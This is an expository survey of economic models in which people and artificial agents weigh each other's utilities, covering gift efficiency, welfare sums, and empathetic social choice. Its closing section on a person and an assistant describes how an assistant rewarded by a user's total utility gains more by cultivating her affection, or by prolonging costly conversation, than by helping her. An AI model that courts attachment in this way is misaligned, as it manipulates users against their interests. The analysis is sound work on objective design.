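Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1981 that gift-giving among more than two people who care about each other is generally not efficient. Pearce found the same for generations that take turns eating from one cake. Heifetz and colleagues reconcile these findings with the theorem by pointing out that, in both cases, people affect each other through more than their happiness. A gift changes what the recipient can eat, and whatever cake one generation eats is gone for the next.

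Altruistic people can give less than would benefit them all. Suppose Romeo and the Nurse each give Juliet's total utility a weight of 0.5, and nobody cares about anyone else. Each can give her a helping of food that costs the giver 1 unit and is worth 1.5 units to her. A gift would lose Romeo 1 unit and return 0.75 through Juliet's happiness, so he keeps his food, and so does the Nurse. If both gave, Juliet would gain 3 units and each giver would gain half a unit. Each gift would also benefit the other giver, but neither takes that benefit into account. There are no loops of caring in this group, so no condition on the weights would exclude the example. *Altruism in Networks* (Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet, 2017), which Heifetz and colleagues cite in connection with Arrow's game, studies altruism among people in a network.

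Markets can fail for a similar reason. Heifetz and colleagues return to Romeo and Juliet, who each start with one portion of spaghetti and get a private payoff equal to the square root of the amount they eat. Romeo puts a weight of 2 on Juliet's total utility, and she puts a weight of 0.25 on his. If each can buy only for themselves, they eat one portion each, and their total utilities are 6 and 2.5. If a planner gives Romeo 0.29 portions and Juliet 1.71, their total utilities rise to about 6.3 and 2.9.

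Allowing Romeo to give food away would solve this couple's problem. He would keep 0.4 portions. This is his favorite split, so no other division could make both happier. Allowing gifts is not enough when there are two givers, as with Romeo and the Nurse.

Heifetz and colleagues give a sufficient condition for efficiency in markets in general when sympathy is linear. The outcome is efficient if, for each person, a slight increase in happiness is worth more to that person, in money, than everyone else's reactions to it are worth combined. Romeo's weight of 2 on Juliet violates this condition when both eat one portion.

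Linear sympathy also predicts all-or-nothing gifts when people value each dollar equally. Someone who divides $10 with a stranger keeps everything if the effective weight on the stranger is below 1, and gives everything away if it is above 1. Jamison notes that people in experiments do neither. If the divider's utility is half their own payoff plus half the square root of the product of the two payoffs, they keep about $8.54, which he says is close to the observed average. He offers this formula only as an illustration, and matching one average isn't enough to establish whether it describes people's feelings.

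### A prisoner's dilemma between altruists

Sympathy changes behavior much more when each person's action affects the other's private payoff. In Jamison's prisoner's dilemma, each player's private payoff is 0 if both cooperate and −6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −9.

He considers three kinds of player, each of whose total utility is a weighted sum of their own private payoff and the other player's total utility. An egoist counts only the private payoff. A half-altruist gives each a weight of 1/2. A jealous player gives the private payoff a weight of 1/3 and the other player's total utility a weight of −2/3.

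| Players | What they do in equilibrium | Total utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two egoists | Both defect | −6, −6 |
| Two half-altruists | Both cooperate | 0, 0 |
| Egoist and half-altruist | The egoist defects, the half-altruist cooperates | 3, −3 |
| Egoist and jealous player | Both defect | −6, 2 |

Two half-altruists cooperate whatever each expects the other to do, because defecting always lowers total utility by 1 unit. When a half-altruist defects against an egoist, the loss is 3 units, so cooperating with an egoist takes less altruism when weights sum to one. Jamison contrasts his half-altruist with Julio Rotemberg's 1994 claim that players cooperate in this game only if both feel altruistic towards each other.

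When an egoist meets a jealous player, both defect, and the result is Pareto optimal. The jealous player enjoys the egoist's misery and would lose 2 units if both cooperated.

The theorem doesn't cover this game, because each player's private payoff depends on both actions. Sympathy can therefore be too weak to prevent an inefficient outcome, even when the equations are well behaved. Suppose both players keep full weight on their own payoffs and give each other's total a weight of 0.2. This is below the threshold of one third that we found for this game, so both defect and have totals of −7.5, when they could have had 0. Two egoists would also defect, but they would feel less bad about the outcome.

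Even very strong sympathy may not help people coordinate. Suppose Romeo and Juliet each get 5 if they both go to one restaurant, 3 if they both go to another, and nothing if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the worse restaurant, both will go there, however much they love each other.

Hatred can leave both players worse off. In Jamison's example, two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. Two selfish firms each produce one third of a unit and earn a profit of about 0.11. Two jealous firms, trying to outdo each other, each produce three sevenths of a unit and earn about 0.06.

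### Paying people who care about their colleagues

An employer can deliberately make each worker's private payoff depend on the other workers' actions. *Contracts with Interdependent Preferences* (Ray and Weretka, 2024) studies a team of n identical workers who each give every colleague's total utility the same weight, α, where |α| must be below 1/(n − 1). Each worker either works hard, which they dislike, or shirks. The employer sees only what each worker produces and wants to induce hard work as cheaply as possible.

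If the workers are indifferent to each other, and one worker's output reveals nothing about another's effort, the employer pays each for their own output alone. If the workers care about each other, the cheapest contract raises everyone's pay when a colleague does well, because they then work harder to avoid hurting their friends. If they dislike each other, the cheapest contract is closer to a tournament, in which a colleague's success reduces one's own pay.

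Sympathy makes a worker's pay depend more on colleagues' output than equally strong ill will does. The employer weights a colleague's output by the effective weight we found for groups with equal sympathy weights. In an example with twenty workers and α = 0.04, each worker's pay responds to a colleague's output about 14 percent as strongly as to the worker's own. With α = −0.04, the response is only about 2.3 percent as strong, and in the opposite direction. The responses differ in size because indirect effects reinforce sympathy but partly offset ill will.

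Ray and Weretka find that when the employer doesn't have to offer more to get people to join the team, love and hatred among workers both reduce the wage bill. Workers may then accept a negative private payoff. An altruist may work hard for little money to protect colleagues' pay, and workers who dislike the others may do the same to keep their colleagues' pay down.

Altruism also has a drawback for the employer. When pay depends on everyone's success, each worker has more reason to work if the others do, so there may be one equilibrium in which all work and another in which they don't. Under natural assumptions about output, a tournament between workers who dislike each other has only one equilibrium. An employer who has to be sure of hard work may therefore prefer workers who dislike each other.

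## Adding up the utilities of people who care about each other

Suppose an outside evaluator, such as a charity or a government office, only wants the members of a group to do well, unlike the employer, who took an interest in workers' feelings in order to pay them less. The evaluator could judge outcomes by adding up the members' total utilities or their private payoffs. The two sums can rank outcomes differently, because each total utility already includes part of other people's payoffs.

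### How much each person counts

Suppose Romeo and the Nurse each give Juliet's total utility a weight of 0.5, and nobody has any other feelings. Romeo's total is his own payoff plus half of Juliet's, the Nurse's is her own plus half of Juliet's, and Juliet's is just her own. The sum of the three totals is

v_Romeo + v_Nurse + 2v_Juliet

Juliet's dinner counts twice as much as Romeo's or the Nurse's because all of it goes into her own total and half of it goes into each of theirs. If a neighbor nobody cares about joined them, his dinner would count only once.

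For any group, column j of (I − A)^(-1), the inverse matrix from the reduced form, lists what one more unit of agent j's private payoff adds to each agent's total utility. An evaluator who adds total utilities therefore gives v_j a weight c_j equal to the sum of that column. Multiplying the list of column sums by I − A gives a list of ones, so

c_j = 1 + a_1j c_1 + a_2j c_2 + … + a_nj c_n

In the sum of utilities, each person's payoff counts once, plus something extra for everyone who cares about that person. The extra is larger if those people are themselves well loved. In the earlier chain of grandmother, daughter and child, with weights of 5, the grandmother's payoff has a weight of 1, the daughter's 6 and the child's 31.

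If each person's weights must sum to one, people who care about others also give up some of their own weight in the sum. Suppose Romeo and the Nurse each put half their weight on their own dinner and half on Juliet's total, while Juliet cares only about her own dinner. The sum of their utilities is 0.5v_Romeo + 0.5v_Nurse + 2v_Juliet. The dinner of a selfish neighbor whom nobody else cares about would have a weight of 1, twice that of Romeo's.

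### When the two sums agree

The two sums rank all outcomes the same way exactly when every column sum is the same positive number. By the formula for c_j, this requires everyone to receive the same total sympathy weight from others, regardless of how much each person gives. If ten people all give each other weights of 0.1, every column sum is 10, so the sum of their total utilities is always ten times the sum of their private payoffs.

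Juliet receives more sympathy than Romeo, so the sums can lead to different conclusions about her. Suppose the evaluator can take food worth 3 units to Romeo and give it to Juliet.

| Juliet's gain from the food | Change in the sum of private payoffs | Change in the sum of total utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | +5 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |

The sums are largest for the same act if she gains more than 3 units or less than 1.5, and for different acts if her gain is between those amounts.

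Even if the sums rank options the same way within a group, they may rank them differently when the choice is between helping that group and helping somebody else. One unit of payoff for any of the ten friends adds 10 units to the sum of total utilities, while one unit for a hermit adds 1. An evaluator who adds total utilities will help one of the friends unless the hermit would gain more than ten times as much. Raising the friends' weights on each other from 0.1 to 0.11 would increase the sum of their total utilities tenfold, even though their payoffs stayed the same.

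### Sympathy for costs as well as benefits

Economists must decide whether to count sympathy when they value public projects. In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2006), Bergstrom argues for using private valuations if people who care about others respect those others' private preferences. The working paper, Bergstrom (2004), begins with two friends, Alice and Bob, who could rent a larger apartment with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for their own room and another $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits total $300 if we count sympathy and $200 if we don't.

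If they take the apartment and split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Each loses $25 and is also sorry about the other's loss, so both are worse off. The $300 includes the pleasure each takes in the other's room but leaves out the regret each feels about the other's rent. Once we include that regret, the larger apartment makes them better off only if the extra rent is below $200.

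The example shows that counting sympathy only for benefits is a mistake, but it doesn't show that adding total utilities is one. Alice and Bob receive equal sympathy, so the sum of their total utilities also falls if they take the apartment.

The mistake can be large in practice. Bergstrom cites a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. If these answers leave out what everyone else would have to pay, adding them up greatly overstates the value of reducing the hazard.

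Bergstrom's general argument is about whether a project could make somebody better off and nobody worse off if its costs were divided suitably. If people's private valuations add up to more than the cost, we can charge each person less than the project is privately worth to them. Everyone's private payoff then rises, and if people are benevolent, so does everyone's total utility. A project that fails this test can still benefit everyone, because a generous person may be happy to pay more than it is privately worth to them.

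A weaker converse also holds. If the private valuations of a small increase in a public good add up to less than its cost, then no increase can benefit everyone, provided three conditions are met. First, people's concern for each other must respect each other's private preferences. Second, redistributing private goods must not be enough to make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Third, preferences and costs must be convex, which means roughly that if everyone prefers each of two affordable outcomes to the present one, a mixture of the two is also affordable and better for everyone.

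To see why, note that a small cut in the public good would then benefit everyone if they shared the savings suitably. If some increase would benefit everyone too, we could mix the cut and the increase so that the amount of the public good stayed the same and everyone was still better off. But this would change only the distribution of private goods, and we assumed that redistribution alone couldn't benefit everyone.

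The first condition excludes people who care about only part of another person's life. If Alice cares about Bob's safety but not about what he pays for it, her concern adds to the benefits but not to the costs. Bergstrom cites Jones-Lee as saying that the right valuation in such cases lies between the private one and the one that includes all concern for others.

This argument works best when the evaluator can share out the costs. If there is one dinner and two hungry people, and nobody can compensate the one who goes without, Bergstrom's test doesn't determine whose payoff should count for more.

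### Counting the same welfare twice

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, compares the two sums, using "welfare" to mean happiness. In the example, the first person cares only about his own welfare, while the second person's utility is her own welfare plus half of the first person's.

| State | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Sum of welfare | Sum of utilities |
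|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| z | 8 | 5 | 13 | 17 |

Both sums are highest in z. If z is impossible, the sum of welfare is higher in x and the sum of utilities is higher in y. Ng thinks x is clearly better. The worse-off person has a welfare of 2 in both states, while the better-off person has 7 in x but only 6 in y. An evaluator who is impartial between the two people should therefore choose x. The sum of utilities is higher in y because it counts the first person's welfare one and a half times, and the first person is the better-off one in y.

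The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of counting on grounds of equality. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) explains Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what others should get. Dworkin thought utilitarianism was appealing because it treats everyone's wishes equally. But if it counts external preferences, a person's chances also depend on the "respect or affection" that others have for him. The column sums measure this dependence. Juliet's dinner counts twice as much as Romeo's because two people love her.

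Hatred has the opposite effect. Suppose n people each give one man's total utility a weight of −0.01, and nobody has any other feelings. His payoff then has a weight of 1 − 0.01n in the sum of total utilities. If fifty people hate him, his payoff counts half as much as anyone else's. If more than a hundred do, the weight is negative, and the evaluator would reduce his payoff even if nobody else's payoff rose. Limiting loops of feeling doesn't rule this out, because he doesn't hate them back and so there is no loop. Mild hatred can therefore justify persecution if the majority is large enough, and Chang makes a similar point against the utilitarian R. M. Hare, who thought that only fantastically intense hatred could justify it.

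Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, proposed in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* to leave preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum of utilities. He argued that our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite. He still counted malicious people as members of the moral community, but "not with [their] whole personality".

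We could try to apply his proposal to our equations by setting negative sympathy weights to zero before solving. Everybody's payoff then has a weight of at least 1, although people whom others love still count for more. But a negative weight doesn't always come from malice. In the earlier example, a Romeo who cared about Juliet's dinner but not about her affection for the Nurse had a negative weight on the Nurse's total utility. Setting that weight to zero would make him appear to care about the Nurse's dinner.

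According to Chang, Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's view that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones. For the people in our equations, this means adding up only their private payoffs.

### A parent whose child thrives

The case for adding total utilities starts from the fact that a parent whose child is thriving usually has a better life than one whose child is ill, even if both eat equally well. An evaluator who adds private payoffs counts the child's illness but not the parent's distress. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains that welfare economists have generally assumed that social welfare rises with each person's utility, and that a person's utility may depend on what happens to others. However, Mori's *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) describes the standard practice as making each person's utility depend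 only on their own consumption, which leaves out the parent's distress.

Chang cites H. L. A. Hart's objection that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang also thinks the charge of double counting begs the question, because counting these preferences is double counting only if we have already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin replied that "double counting" was only a summary of his argument, which is that a person's share shouldn't depend on how popular he is. Hart's objection does not address that argument.

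If we judge a change by the sum of private payoffs, we may also reject something that everyone wants. Suppose two parents each give their child's total utility a weight of 0.75, and the child cares about neither of them. If each parent gives up 1 unit, the child gains 1.5 units. Each parent's total utility then rises by 0.125 and the child's by 1.5, but the sum of private payoffs falls by 0.5.

We can work out when this is possible by adding up the rows of v = (I − A)U. The sum of private payoffs is a weighted sum of total utilities, in which each person's total is weighted by 1 minus the sum of the sympathy weights others give them. The child's total is weighted by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If nobody receives sympathy weights that add up to more than 1, any change that raises everyone's total utility also raises the sum of private payoffs.

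An evaluator who prefers to sum private payoffs could let the parents make the sacrifice and use the sum only to divide public resources. Dworkin's view leaves less room for this, because he would also disregard personal preferences that derive from external ones, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that this would give a planner a reason to make environmentalists recycle less. Chang would let people act on their concern for others in their own lives, and exclude external preferences only when satisfying them would impose on somebody else.

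### Feelings and pure concern

Ng accepts part of each side's argument because he distinguishes two things a sympathy weight can represent. If a mother suffers when her child dies, her welfare is lower, and Ng would count that suffering in full. But she may also want her child to do well apart from any effect on her own happiness. Ng would leave out this pure concern, because the sum already includes the child's welfare.

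To show that pure concern exists, Ng imagines that you have two seconds to press one of two buttons. One gives you slightly more happiness than the other but sends everyone else to hell. You will forget the choice immediately, so guilt can't affect your happiness. He thinks most people would give up the extra happiness.

We can apply his distinction by splitting each sympathy weight into a felt part and pure concern, then solving the equations with only the felt parts. If a mother's weight on her child is 0.5, of which 0.3 is felt, and nobody else cares about anyone else, the child's payoff counts 1.3 times in the resulting sum, compared with once in the sum of private payoffs and 1.5 times in the sum of total utilities.

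The felt part of a person's sympathy weight is hard to measure. Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness and only secondarily for their own. If he is right, we can infer parents' whole sympathy weight from the sacrifices they are willing to make, but the felt part may be much smaller.

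He also argues that people want real outcomes and not just the belief that they have achieved them. Suppose a woman's son emigrates and does well, but she never hears about it. Her desire for his success is satisfied, but she is no happier. Her total utility therefore rises if utility means getting what one wants, but not if it means happiness.

Counting only felt effects still gives more weight to people whom others love. Ng imagines a lottery that decides which of two people must die, one with no close friends and the other with many loving relatives. He expects most people to hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering. But we can hope for that result and still think it would be wrong to rig the lottery. Because the extra suffering is real, counting it is not double counting, and an evaluator who refuses to rig the lottery needs another reason, such as Dworkin's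 concern for equality.

### Letting the group set the weights

Private payoffs needn't all have the same weight. Mori assumes that if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should follow that person's preference. The other assumptions are that society and its members rank gambles by expected utility, and that each member's concern for their own outcome is separate from their concern for others. Mori proves that society must then maximize a sum of private payoffs with positive weights. People's concern for each other can affect only the weights.

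In a benevolent group with a sensible solution, both of our sums have this form, so the principle allows either. But it rules out the sum of total utilities in the case of the man whom more than a hundred people hate, because that sum would give his payoff a negative weight.

Mori also proposes a way to choose the weights. Each person's preferences imply a ratio between the weights on any two people's payoffs, and society's ratio is the geometric mean of everyone's ratios. Suppose Romeo's weight on Juliet is 0.8 and hers on him is 0.2. He counts her payoff 0.8 times as much as his own, and she counts hers 5 times as much as his. The geometric mean is √(0.8 × 5) = 2, so her payoff gets twice the weight of his. Adding their total utilities would give it only 1.5 times the weight, so in this case Mori's method gives even more weight to the person who receives more love.

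Unlike either sum, this method doesn't need a common unit of happiness. If we measure Juliet's happiness in units one tenth the size, her numbers rise tenfold and the ratio falls from 2 to 0.2, so society's ranking stays the same. However, everyone must give some positive weight to everyone else. If Juliet cared nothing for Romeo, her ratio would be infinite and the method wouldn't work. Mori also accepts that society may sometimes overrule a preference that all its members share.

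## Artificial agents that weigh each other's utilities

The designer of an artificial agent has to choose how it weighs others' interests, whereas people's feelings for each other exist before anyone evaluates them. The designer makes this choice by writing the agent's objective, the quantity it acts to increase. If the agent should take Juliet's interests into account, its objective can include her private payoff, her stated satisfaction or her total utility.

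As before, putting weight on her total utility can create a loop, but putting weight on her private payoff or on a rating she gives only once can't, since that rating is a fixed number. But if the agent keeps asking for ratings, and her answers depend on how the agent is doing, each new rating corresponds to another round of sympathy, and the designer has in effect chosen to put weight on her total utility.

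Stated satisfaction is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include sympathy for others. Suppose Romeo and Juliet have sympathy weights of 0.5 and get private payoffs of 10 and 4 from dinner. Asked how satisfied they are, they might report their total utilities, 16 and 12. A program that treats these as private payoffs and applies the weights again gets 29.3 and 26.7. It also calculates that Romeo would give up 0.8 units of his own dinner for one more unit of Juliet's, when he would give up only 0.5.

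### Empathy on a social network

*Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Boutilier, 2014) compares two of these objectives for programs that choose one option, such as a restaurant or a political representative, for a whole group. In the local model, each person's utility is a weighted average of their own private payoff and their neighbors' private payoffs. This suits a parent who wants the children to enjoy a film. The global model replaces the neighbors' private payoffs with their total utilities. It suits companies in a supply chain, because each company depends on the success of its suppliers, which depend on suppliers of their own.

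In both models, people tell the program only their own preferences and how much they care about each neighbor, so they don't need to know what their neighbors want. *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson, 2019), an expanded version of the work, suggests learning private preferences from what people choose when they are alone. For example, someone may watch horror films alone but prefer an action film with friends.

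The global model has exactly one solution if no weight is negative, each person's weights sum to one, and everyone keeps some weight on their own payoff. Each person's weights on others then sum to less than one, so the system passes the dominant diagonal test.

Salehi-Abari and Boutilier also give a weaker condition, which lets some people put no weight on their own payoff as long as every closed cluster includes someone who puts some weight on theirs. A cluster is closed if its members care about nobody outside it. They add that solutions exist if everyone is connected to everyone else and the lengths of the network's loops have no common factor. This does not make the solution unique. If three people each split all their weight equally between the other two, the network meets the condition, but any utility level that all three share is a solution.

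In one of their examples, four people choose among options a, b and c. Each gets a payoff of 2 from their favorite, 1 from their second choice and 0 from their last. From best to worst, the first person ranks the options a, b, c; the second a, c, b; the third b, a, c; and the fourth c, b, a. The table shows how much each person's payoff counts in the sum of utilities, and the sum for each option.

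| Model | Weights of the four people | Sum for a | Sum for b | Sum for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Local | 0.7, 0.4, 1.5, 1.4 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Global | 0.71, 0.27, 0.65, 2.36 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Each model selects a different option. (The 2019 paper reports 3.3 for option a in the local model, but its weights give 3.7, and b wins either way.) The first two people care a lot about the third, who puts a weight of only 0.2 on their own payoff and 0.6 on the fourth person. In the global model, most of the concern for the third person therefore passes on to the fourth, who puts a weight of 0.8 on their own payoff.

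### Computing the global model

Solving the equations directly is impractical for a large network because the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of people. Salehi-Abari and colleagues instead update the utilities in rounds. If the program starts from private payoffs, the first round gives the local model. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most 1 minus the smallest weight anyone places on their own payoff. If everyone places a weight of 0.25 on their own payoff, sixteen rounds reduce the error to about 1 percent of its original size. If one person's weight is only 0.01, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459 rounds.

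A program that only needs the best option can often stop sooner. After each round, it discards any option whose estimated sum of utilities trails the leader's by more than the largest error still possible. Suppose two agents in a ring of three get a payoff of 1 from option a and nothing from b, while the third gets 1 from b and nothing from a. The first two each put a weight of 0.3 on their own payoff and 0.7 on the next agent's utility, and the third puts 0.9 on its own payoff and 0.1 on the first agent's utility. After five rounds, the estimated sums are 0.92 for a and 2.05 for b. The gap of 1.12 exceeds the largest error still possible, 1.01, so the program chooses b, although two of the three agents get a higher payoff from a.

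### What it costs to ignore empathy

Salehi-Abari and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 people to measure how much the choice of model matters. They assumed that one model described people's utilities correctly and had the program use another. In the main experiment, everyone kept a weight of 0.25 on their own payoff and ranked five options at random, and payoffs fell evenly from the first choice to the last.

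When the global model was correct, a program that ignored empathy chose the wrong option in 51 percent of 2,500 runs. Its average loss was 22 percent of the difference between the best and worst options, but only 1.8 percent of the best option's total, because random rankings make all the options nearly equal. A program that used the local model chose the wrong option in about 12 percent of runs and lost about 1 percent of the difference.

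The simulations also used 3,800 complete rankings of nine candidates from the 2002 Irish general election. Ignoring empathy led to the wrong choice in 39 percent of runs with the same evenly spaced payoffs, and in 23 percent when only a voter's first choice had any value. The rankings came from real voters, but the networks and the sympathy weights did not. The experiments therefore show how often ignoring empathy would lead to the wrong choice if people had these utilities, but they don't test whether people have them.

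The local model approximates the global model well only in some networks. It did so in the main experiment, where everyone's concern was returned, but not when concern ran mostly in one direction, as it might from employees to managers. In a one-way chain, concern extends only one link in the local model but reaches the end of the chain in the global model.

In another simulation, each of 1,000 people gained 1 unit from their favorite of five goods and nothing from the others. There were 100 copies of each good. To maximize the sum of total utilities, the program gave each good first to the people with the largest weights among those who wanted it. Weighting everyone equally lost about 7.9 percent of the achievable sum, but one round of updating the weights reduced this loss to about 0.25 percent.

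Dworkin's objection to making people's shares depend on their popularity applies directly to this program. Someone who keeps a weight of 0.25 and whom nobody else cares about gets the lowest priority for a good that others also want.

### Learning the weights

These programs need weights that represent how much people care about each other. *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) infers the weights from a few comparisons. Experts first compare the options independently, and the program derives their private payoffs from these answers. They then see each other's payoffs, talk, and make some further comparisons. The program looks for all the tables of weights that could explain these later answers. One expert's relationship to another is "necessary" if every such table has the first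 putting a positive weight on the second's payoff, and "possible" if at least one does.

In a hypothetical example, ten experts choose a building material for emergency shelters. The program must infer how the experts weigh each other from four comparisons and two facts about the weights. Many tables of weights fit this information. The paper selects nine for different purposes, of which seven lead to bamboo and two to lumber. The choice of material therefore depends partly on which kind of network the analyst prefers.

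The method also fits the weights to private payoffs and then, for one of the nine networks, uses the same numbers as weights on total utilities. In that network, the experts form a ring, and each gives a weight of 0.01 to itself and 0.99 to the next. If the weights apply to payoffs, the third expert nearly copies the fourth and ranks lumber first and bamboo fourth. If they apply to total utilities, all ten experts count everyone's payoffs almost equally, with weights between 0.096 and 0.105, and the third expert ranks bamboo first. Both readings fit all four comparisons in the data, so deciding between them would require another comparison, such as asking the third expert to choose between lumber and bamboo.

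### Machines that count payoffs

Engineers have also built concern for others into the objectives of robots and wireless devices. In *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, Butler and Egerstedt (2025) adapt the rule from biology that an animal should help a relative if the relative's gain, multiplied by how closely they are related, is at least the animal's own loss. They measure gains and losses by each robot's progress toward its goal, and replace relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the helping robot's own.

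Two simulated robots that repel each other at close range would normally get stuck when they have to swap places. Under the rule, they get past each other, and if one has a less important task, it backs up and takes the longer way around. In a simulation with eight robots, one task had an importance of 1,000,000, another 1,000 and the rest 1. The other robots adjusted their movements to avoid hindering the robot with the most important task.

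Such large weights work because they apply to progress, which is a private payoff. If they applied to total utilities, the equations would fail for any two robots, because the robots' weights on each other are reciprocal ratios of their importances and so multiply to 1. When applied to payoffs, the same weights make the two robots rank outcomes identically.

*How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (Rossi, Tcheukam and Tembine, 2017) likewise adds a multiple of other agents' payoffs to each agent's own. In one example, two wireless devices share a channel, and if both transmit at once, neither message gets through. A selfish device loses nothing by transmitting when the other does, so both may keep transmitting forever. A device that gives any positive weight to the other's success does better by waiting when the other transmits.

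A designer can do the same with agents that learn from numerical rewards by training each agent on a mixture of everyone's rewards. The agents weigh each other's payoffs if the mixture contains only rewards from the task. They weigh each other's total utilities if it contains the other agents' mixed rewards, even if the program never solves any equations.

Suppose the program uses the other agents' mixed rewards from the previous step because it doesn't yet know the current ones. If two agents give each other weights of 0.5, the effect of a reward soon fades, but if the weights are 1.1, a reward of 1 unit still adds about 13,800 units to the same agent's mixed reward a hundred steps later. The agent would then learn mainly from events that its current action cannot change.

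### Copies and small errors

The remaining results are derivations from the equations, not observations of working systems.

An operator can easily run more copies of an artificial agent, but each additional copy lowers the limit on the weights the copies can give each other's utilities. Suppose each copy has a private payoff of 1 and gives a weight of 0.03 to the total utility of every other copy.

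| Number of copies | Total utility of each | Effective weight on another copy's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| 21 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 31 | 10 | 0.23 |
| 34 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 35 | −50 | reversed |

Adding the thirty-fifth copy reverses all the agents' objectives, even though their code is unchanged. One more unit of payoff for any copy now lowers that copy's total utility by about 0.5 and every other copy's by about 1.5. A test with ten copies would not reveal this.

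The designer can avoid the problem by giving each agent a fixed amount of concern to divide among the others. The rule that weights sum to one does this. If the weights on others always add up to 0.9, each agent's total is 10 no matter how many copies there are.

This does not stop people from using copies to gain influence. Suppose a program maximizes the sum of total utilities, and a user launches 100 agents that each give her total utility a weight of 0.05. Her payoff then counts six times in the sum. If she doesn't care about the agents, no loop forms between her and them, so a limit on loops wouldn't prevent this. A program that adds up only people's private payoffs would ignore the weight the agents give her utility.

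Small errors in the weights can matter even when the number of agents is fixed. In the earlier group of 101 agents, weights of 0.0099 on total utility gave an effective weight of 0.50 on each other agent's payoff. Lowering every weight by about 1 percent, to 0.0098, reduces the effective weight to 0.33. A program that rounded 0.0099 to three decimal places would store 0.010, at which the equations have no solution unless the payoffs sum to zero. A designer who wants agents to count each other's payoffs half as much as their own should therefore enter 0.5 as a weight on payoffs.

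### Solving past the limit

When the weights are too high, the result also depends on how the program computes the utilities. For two agents with weights of 2, a standard linear solver returns the reversed solution and reports no error. An agent that acts on this solution will try to reduce both payoffs.

Updating in rounds makes the totals grow without bound, which makes the failure easier to notice. But it may go unnoticed if the program always stops after a fixed number of rounds. After any odd number of rounds, each agent's effective weight on the other's payoff is 2. After an even number, the weight is lower: 0.4 after two rounds, 0.48 after four, and closer to 0.5 as the number increases. An agent would therefore give away the larger of two helpings if it ran five rounds but keep it if it ran six.

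The two wireless devices show how a reversed solution could affect behavior. Suppose each gives the other's total utility a weight of 2, and a message that gets through is worth 1 to its sender. If only one device transmits, the solver gives the sender a total utility of −1/3 and the other device −2/3. If both transmit or both wait, their totals are zero. Each device therefore does best by copying the other, and no message gets through. If each device instead gave the other's payoff a weight of 2, one would transmit while the other waited.

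If no weight is negative, the program can detect these failures by solving the equations with every private payoff set to 1 before using the real payoffs. The weights are within the limit if and only if a solution exists and all the totals are positive. If some weights are negative, the program has to check the principal minors instead.

### A person and an assistant

Suppose Juliet uses an artificial assistant whose objective is twice her total utility, and which has no private payoff. Her private payoff is 10. If she doesn't care about the assistant, her total is 10 and the assistant's is 20. If she gives its total a weight of 0.4, the product of the two weights is 0.8, and the totals rise to 50 and 100, even though her private payoff is still 10.

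As long as Juliet's weight on the assistant's utility stays fixed and below 0.5, her affection has no effect on what the assistant chooses. But an assistant may be able to change how people feel about it. If her weight starts at zero, raising her private payoff from 10 to 11 would raise the assistant's total utility from 20 to 22. Raising her weight to 0.1 instead would raise it to 25. An objective based on her total utility can therefore reward an assistant more for winning her affection than for helping her. If the objective were twice her private payoff, her affection alone would not increase it.

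A private payoff gives the assistant another reason to seek affection. Suppose an extra hour of conversation lowers Juliet's private payoff by 1 unit and raises the assistant's by 3. If she gives the assistant's total utility a weight of 0.3, she will want to stop, because her gain from its happiness is smaller than her private loss. If the weight is 0.4, both will want to continue, although she still benefits only through her concern for the assistant.

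Now suppose Juliet cares about the Nurse with a weight of 0.5. An assistant with no direct concern for the Nurse will still count the Nurse's payoff half as much as Juliet's. If Juliet hates Tybalt with a weight of −0.5, the assistant adopts that weight too, and would accept a loss of 1 unit for Juliet to cause Tybalt a loss of more than 2. An assistant that weighs only Juliet's private payoff doesn't adopt either weight.

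A third person can also push the system past its limit. Suppose Juliet gives the assistant a weight of 0.4, the assistant gives her a weight of 2, and she and the Nurse give each other weights of 0.5. Either pair would pass the test alone, but the determinant for all three is 1 − 0.8 − 0.25 = −0.05, so one more unit of payoff for Juliet lowers the assistant's total by 40. Testing the assistant with Juliet alone would not reveal this, because it depends on her friendship with the Nurse, who may never have used the assistant.

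Suppose an assistant serves many people and gives each person's total utility a weight of 0.5, while each person gives the assistant's total utility a weight of 0.1. The product of the two weights is 0.05 for each person, and these products must add up to less than one, so the system works with nineteen users but not with twenty. With a million users, each product would have to be below one millionth. If the assistant instead divides a total weight of 0.5 equally among its users, the products add up to 0.05 for any number of users.

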